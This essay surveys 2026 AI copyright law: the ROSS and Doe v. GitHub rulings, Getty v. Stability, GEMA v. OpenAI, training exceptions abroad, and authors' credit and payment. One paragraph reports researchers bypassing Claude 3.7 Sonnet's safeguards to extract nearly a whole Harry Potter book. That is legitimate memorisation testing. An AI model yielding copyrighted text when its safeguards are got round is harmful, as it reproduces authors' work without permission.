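On 29 September 2026 a US appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time, and the copyright owner won. The case concerned a legal search engine built by the start-up ROSS Intelligence. Users typed a question in ordinary language, and the engine returned passages from court opinions, which nobody owns.

To train the engine, ROSS needed examples of legal questions with good and bad answers. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with one question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The passages labelled "great" were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

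Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that copyright protected the 2,243 headnotes at issue and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had first planned to leave fair use to a jury, but the ABA Journal reported that he changed his mind in February 2025.

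ROSS argued that the headnotes were too close to the court opinions to be original. The appeals court answered that editors had to choose which point to cover and which facts to include, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Authors Alliance objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, because protecting the words would then protect the idea too. For the same reason, nobody could hold copyright in the one-line statement of a lemma.

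The objection has some force, since a short and accurate summary of a narrow legal rule can't vary much, and Westlaw told its editors to generally follow the court's language. But Bibas compared the texts one by one and ruled only on headnotes that clearly differed from the opinions and that ROSS's questions closely resembled, so the editors must have had some choice of words in those cases.

On fair use, ROSS's best point was that its users never saw a headnote. ROSS Intelligence (2025) told the court that it had trained on 0.076% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes and that its answers contained no Westlaw content. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, goes through the court's reply factor by factor:

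- **Purpose.** Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a product that does the same. The court called this "minimally transformative, at best".
- **Nature of the work.** The headnotes were published and largely factual, which slightly favoured ROSS.
- **Amount.** ROSS took more than it needed, because it could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions. It used headnotes because they were quicker, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".
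- **Market.** ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw and advertised it as one.

Bibas had gone further on market harm, reasoning that it was enough for ROSS's copying to affect a potential market for AI training data. The law professor Matthew Sag, in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), criticised the decision for barely engaging with earlier cases, but accepted that the finding of market harm might be reasonable given how openly ROSS set out to compete. A lost fee for training data is a weaker ground for finding harm, because the owner could always have charged a fee, so every unlicensed use would count as harmful. Chhabria refused to count lost fees for that reason. Alsup didn't count them either, reasoning that the Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to exploit such a market.

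The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in California, where authors have brought many of the cases. It also concerned a system that generated no text of its own. Madigan (2026) states his conclusion in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, and it is the one to expect from the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately.

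A journal publisher could make this argument about mathematics. It might say that its papers help readers find and use proofs, and that a model trained on them to produce proofs has much the same purpose. The developer would answer that nobody cancels a journal subscription because a model can prove theorems, and that ROSS had a free alternative, whereas nobody can learn recent mathematics without reading recent papers. I think the developer has the stronger argument for now, although a model that answers questions about published papers looks much more like a substitute for them.

 

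*Ross* also shows how a claim over wording can protect something that copyright leaves free. Much of what ROSS gained from Westlaw was the editors' judgement of which passage answers which question. Anyone may use that judgement, but ROSS copied the editors' sentences to get it, which gave Thomson Reuters grounds to sue. A company that trains a model on a proof also has to copy it first, unlike a person who reads the proof and explains it to a colleague.

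### Rules for training outside the United States

Under European Union legislation passed in 2019, companies may copy works they can lawfully access to mine them for patterns, unless the copyright owner has opted out. An author can opt out if she still owns the copyright and knows how, but she gets no payment or credit if she doesn't opt out. Lawyers still dispute how far this exception to copyright covers training a model like ChatGPT.

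In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed. A central body would collect a share of the developers' revenue and distribute it to copyright owners, including many who could never afford to sue. But owners would lose the power to refuse, which some illustrators and novelists care about more than the money.

### Copying in what the model writes

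When a model reproduces a writer's text, her copyright claim doesn't depend on whether the training was lawful. In the United States, she has to prove that the output was copied from her work and is substantially similar to the parts copyright protects. Judges set aside ideas, facts and stock elements, then ask, roughly, whether an ordinary reader would think the output took its expression from her work.

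AI makes copying easier to prove, because a company can't say it never saw an obscure book that was in its training data, but similarity is as hard to prove as ever. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that a freelance artist accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to turn his artwork into covers for Sandra Brown's novels. A New York judge dismissed the claims because the artist hadn't shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art.

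Most academic claims fail the same test. Most scholars would call the renamed "resonance graph" proposal in Gupta and Pruthi's experiment plagiarism, but it probably didn't infringe copyright, because it copied the method but not the sentences. The same would be true if a model rewrote a mathematician's proof in new notation.

Word-for-word copying does happen, mostly with famous books. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper, Percy Liang and others published *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They cut books into passages of 100 tokens, gave a model the first 50, and calculated how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50. To have an even chance of getting 50 tokens right in a row, a model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average:

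$$0.986^{50}\approx 0.5$$

A model can't do that by guessing what a typical novelist would write next. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached this level for 42% of the first Harry Potter book and 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, after whom the case against Meta is named.

Cooper, Liang and two colleagues tested commercial models in a later study, published in January 2026. After they bypassed its safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly 96% of the same Harry Potter book almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 77% without any bypass, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%. All these models are now old, and developers may have improved their filters since.

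Developers point out that nobody reads Harry Potter this way, and that researchers had to work to extract the text. That is a fair reply to a claim about lost sales, but a less convincing one to the charge that the model contains a copy of the book. The studies also help J. K. Rowling far more than Kadrey. Models memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so an obscure writer is less likely to find her own words in an output, just as she is less likely to be cited.

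### Whether the model itself is a copy

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached different conclusions within a week of each other on whether a trained model can itself be an unlawful copy.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that any had taken place in Britain, and its claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected that claim because the model doesn't store or reproduce the photographs. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

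Getty did win a small part of its trade mark claim, because early versions of the model had sometimes put a garbled Getty or iStock watermark on the pictures they made. The watermarks credited Getty with pictures that none of its photographers had taken, and the photographers whose work the model had learned from still went unnamed.

In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns from all their training data and don't store particular songs, and that users are responsible for what they ask for. The court rejected both arguments. It held that the lyrics were present in the model's parameters, that this counted as copying, and that the EU's exception for text mining didn't cover it. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

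The two decisions are easier to reconcile than they look. GEMA could show that the model reproduced particular songs almost exactly, whereas Getty's remaining claim didn't depend on Stable Diffusion reproducing any particular photograph. A court could reasonably hold that a model contains only the works it can reproduce almost exactly. By that test, the figures for Llama would mean that it contains much of Harry Potter and hardly any of *Sandman Slim*.

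Summaries are a harder case for copyright than recitation. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice about a case in which Google's chatbot had summarised a news article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to an aquarium near Lake Balaton. The publisher says the chatbot's answer used too much of its article. The Hungarian court also asked whether training involves copying at all, and whether the EU's exception covers it. Courts throughout the EU must follow the Court of Justice's answers. News publishers have more to gain from the case than scholars do, because EU law gives them an extra right over online use of their articles.

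### Losing the author's name

Many countries give authors a legal right to credit. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires its members to let an author "claim authorship of the work" and object to distortions that would harm her reputation. Lawyers call these moral rights. The author keeps them even after selling her copyright, so a mathematician who has transferred the copyright in her paper to a journal can still insist on having her name on it.

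The right attaches to the work and not to the ideas in it, so it gives predecessors less than it seems to. Kun might have a claim in Germany or France if a chatbot printed two pages of his paper without his name, but he would have none if it only used his theorem. Authors also don't always have a remedy when a model wrongly attributes words to them. The Munich court rejected GEMA's complaint that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters, which was the only part of GEMA's case it rejected.

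The United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989 without creating a general right to credit. A 1990 law gives a right to credit to people who make paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and some photographs, but only if the work exists as a single copy or in a signed and numbered edition of no more than 200. The law doesn't cover books, papers or software.

In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court closed off another route to credit. Dastar had re-edited an out-of-copyright television series about the Second World War and sold it as its own without crediting the people who made it. The Court held that trade mark law didn't require a credit. It noted how hard it would be to decide who deserved one when a work has many contributors, and said the law didn't demand a "search for the source of the Nile and all its tributaries". The sources of a machine-written proof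 are probably hard to trace too.

A section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to remove "copyright management information", such as the title, the author's name and the terms of use attached to a work. The claimant has to show that whoever removed it knew, or had reason to know, that this would help or hide an infringement. But she doesn't need to have registered her copyright, and damages are $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. So the section has attracted people who want a remedy for lost credit, and companies fear it because a model can produce a great many outputs.

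### Doe v. GitHub

Programmers who publish open-source code often let anyone copy and change it for free, on condition that every copy includes the author's name and copyright notice. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over software for model railways, an appeals court held that someone who ignored such terms could be infringing copyright, and that programmers can benefit economically from credit even when they charge nothing for their code.

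GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the largest host of open-source code. Its Copilot tool writes code using a model that OpenAI trained on public projects on GitHub. Programmers sued the three companies in 2022. They alleged that Copilot sometimes produced almost exact copies of their code without their names or licence terms, and that this amounted to removing that information.

In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Eric Miller ruled against the programmers on 16 September 2026. He accepted that they faced a substantial enough risk of harm to bring the case. But he held that Copilot doesn't remove anything from an existing copy, because it creates "new works that never contained that information".

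The programmers have a good argument about fairness, since they asked only for credit and Copilot users can now get the same code without giving it. But the companies have the better argument about the statute, because it is hard to say that a name was removed from a file that never contained one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported the companies in court. Writing for the group in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the court's refusal to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability. Under the programmers' reading, someone who typed out a few lines of code from memory and forgot the author's name might have had to pay thousands of dollars.

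The ruling doesn't end every claim of this kind. The programmers also argued that the companies had removed their names when preparing the training data, but Miller declined to consider this because they had raised it too late. The appeal also didn't cover their claims for breach of contract, which rest on the licences.

PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the decision, the day after it was issued, in another case against a group of music publishers who had sued over song lyrics. The judge was due to hear both sides' motions on 21 October. The decision should help Anthropic if the publishers are complaining about names missing from Claude's answers, but much less if the complaint is about names removed before training.

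The claim that comes closest to a legal duty to cite has mostly failed, including when it concerns training data. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria held that Meta couldn't have removed copyright management information to hide an infringement, because its training was fair use and so didn't infringe. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that another California judge dismissed an artist's claim that Meta had removed such information from art used for training, though the artist may file a revised claim.

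### Being paid and being named

Someone who wins a copyright claim over the use of their work may still not get what they wanted. Bartz and the other authors in the Anthropic settlement will receive money, but Claude doesn't have to mention them. By contrast, a mathematician whose lemma is cited in a famous machine-written proof gets credit but no money.

| What happens | Is she paid? | Is she named? |
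|---|---|---|
| A paper cites her theorem | No | Yes |
| She shares in the Anthropic settlement | About $3,000 a book, often split with her publisher | Not in anything Claude writes |
| Her publisher licenses her work for training | Only if her contract gives her a share | Only if the licence requires it |
| Someone copies her open-source code and follows the licence | No | Yes |
| A model uses her idea in new words | No | Only if the user or company chooses to cite her |

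Licences could provide both payment and credit. The law firm Stevens & Lee, in *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, predicted before the *Ross* ruling that a win for Thomson Reuters would speed up licensing deals. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with the German news publisher Axel Springer provided for payment, as well as attribution and links when ChatGPT summarises the publisher's articles. But such links work only for articles the system has looked up, not for material the model was trained on.

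Scholars are badly placed to bargain for payment or credit, because their publishers often own the copyright. In May 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced that Microsoft would pay it an initial $10 million for access to its content. Many Taylor & Francis authors complained that nobody had asked them. An author whose work was included might receive a small royalty, depending on her contract. If a model later uses her method to prove something important, she will still depend on whoever writes up the proof to look for her work and cite it.
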